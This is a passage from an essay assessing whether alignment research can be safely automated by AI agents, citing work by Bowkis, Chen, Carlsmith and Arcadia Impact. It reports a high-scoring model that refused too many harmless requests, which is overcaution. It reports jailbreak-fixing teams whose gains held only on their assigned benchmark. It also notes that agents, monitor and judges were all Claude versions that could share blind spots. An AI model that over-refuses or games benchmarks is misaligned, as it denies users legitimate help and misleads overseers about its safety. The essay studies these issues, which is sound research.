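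Other sciences have recovered from shared errors because later experiments exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. In alignment, the experiment that exposes the error may be the release of a dangerous model. This is the best reason to think premature consensus is worse in this field than in others. The claim that AI research will have more correlated errors than human research has weaker support. Bowkis and colleagues base it on shared weights, data and training. Their argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of research errors, and human alignment researchers also share assumptions and methods.

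They mention in passing that steering a body of research is another of these hard-to-check tasks, including judging whether the research is broad enough. So the agents may misjudge how well they have divided their labour, and a planner can't simply ask them.

#### Replies

Chen and colleagues reply that their kind of work is comparatively safe to automate, because they use benchmarks to judge whether a fix succeeds. The first version of their report contrasted "an objective benchmark" with "a fallible human". A retitled version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), draws a more modest contrast between benchmarks chosen in advance and open-ended human judgement.

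The change is an improvement because people still have to choose the benchmarks well, and the study shows how much depends on their choice. Three teams working on jailbreaks each improved on the single benchmark they were given, but their average change on unseen tests was close to zero. In another run, the researchers rejected the highest-scoring model, which had more than twice the eventual winner's score, because it refused too many harmless requests. They had expected this problem and set up a check for it. Without that check, the whole team would have been building on a model that looked safe mainly because it was unhelpful. The agents, the monitor and the judge in the audits were all versions of Claude, so they could share blind spots that neither the benchmarks nor the audits reveal.

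A more ambitious reply is that research with a score can help with research that lacks one. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of empirical work on ways of evaluating AI output, which would then help people check harder research. Anthropic similarly hopes that if copies in the April experiment found a general way to train strong models from weak supervision, the same method might train agents to do research that people can't grade reliably. Bowkis and colleagues see a difficulty with any such plan, because people can't confirm that success on an easier task has carried over to a harder one they can't grade. The April methods had mixed results on code and in production, which shows that success often doesn't carry over even between tasks that do have scores.

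A laboratory could also protect itself by trusting AI research less. In the example of the ten papers, a reader who knows about the shared theory arrives at 9% and isn't misled. The danger is then less false confidence than a lot of research that adds very little. But discounting the research this way works only if readers know which assumptions the papers share, and the volume of research makes that hard. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which presents three case studies from the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled batches of code changes. Researchers who looked through them often formed biased or incorrect impressions.

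*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different safety techniques would fail under the same conditions, and recommends that future research favour techniques that are unlikely to fail when the leading ones do. A planner dividing labour by this rule would sometimes assign copies to a less promising technique because it would fail for different reasons. The analysis is theoretical and covers only a sample of techniques, so the planner would first have to find out which techniques actually fail together.
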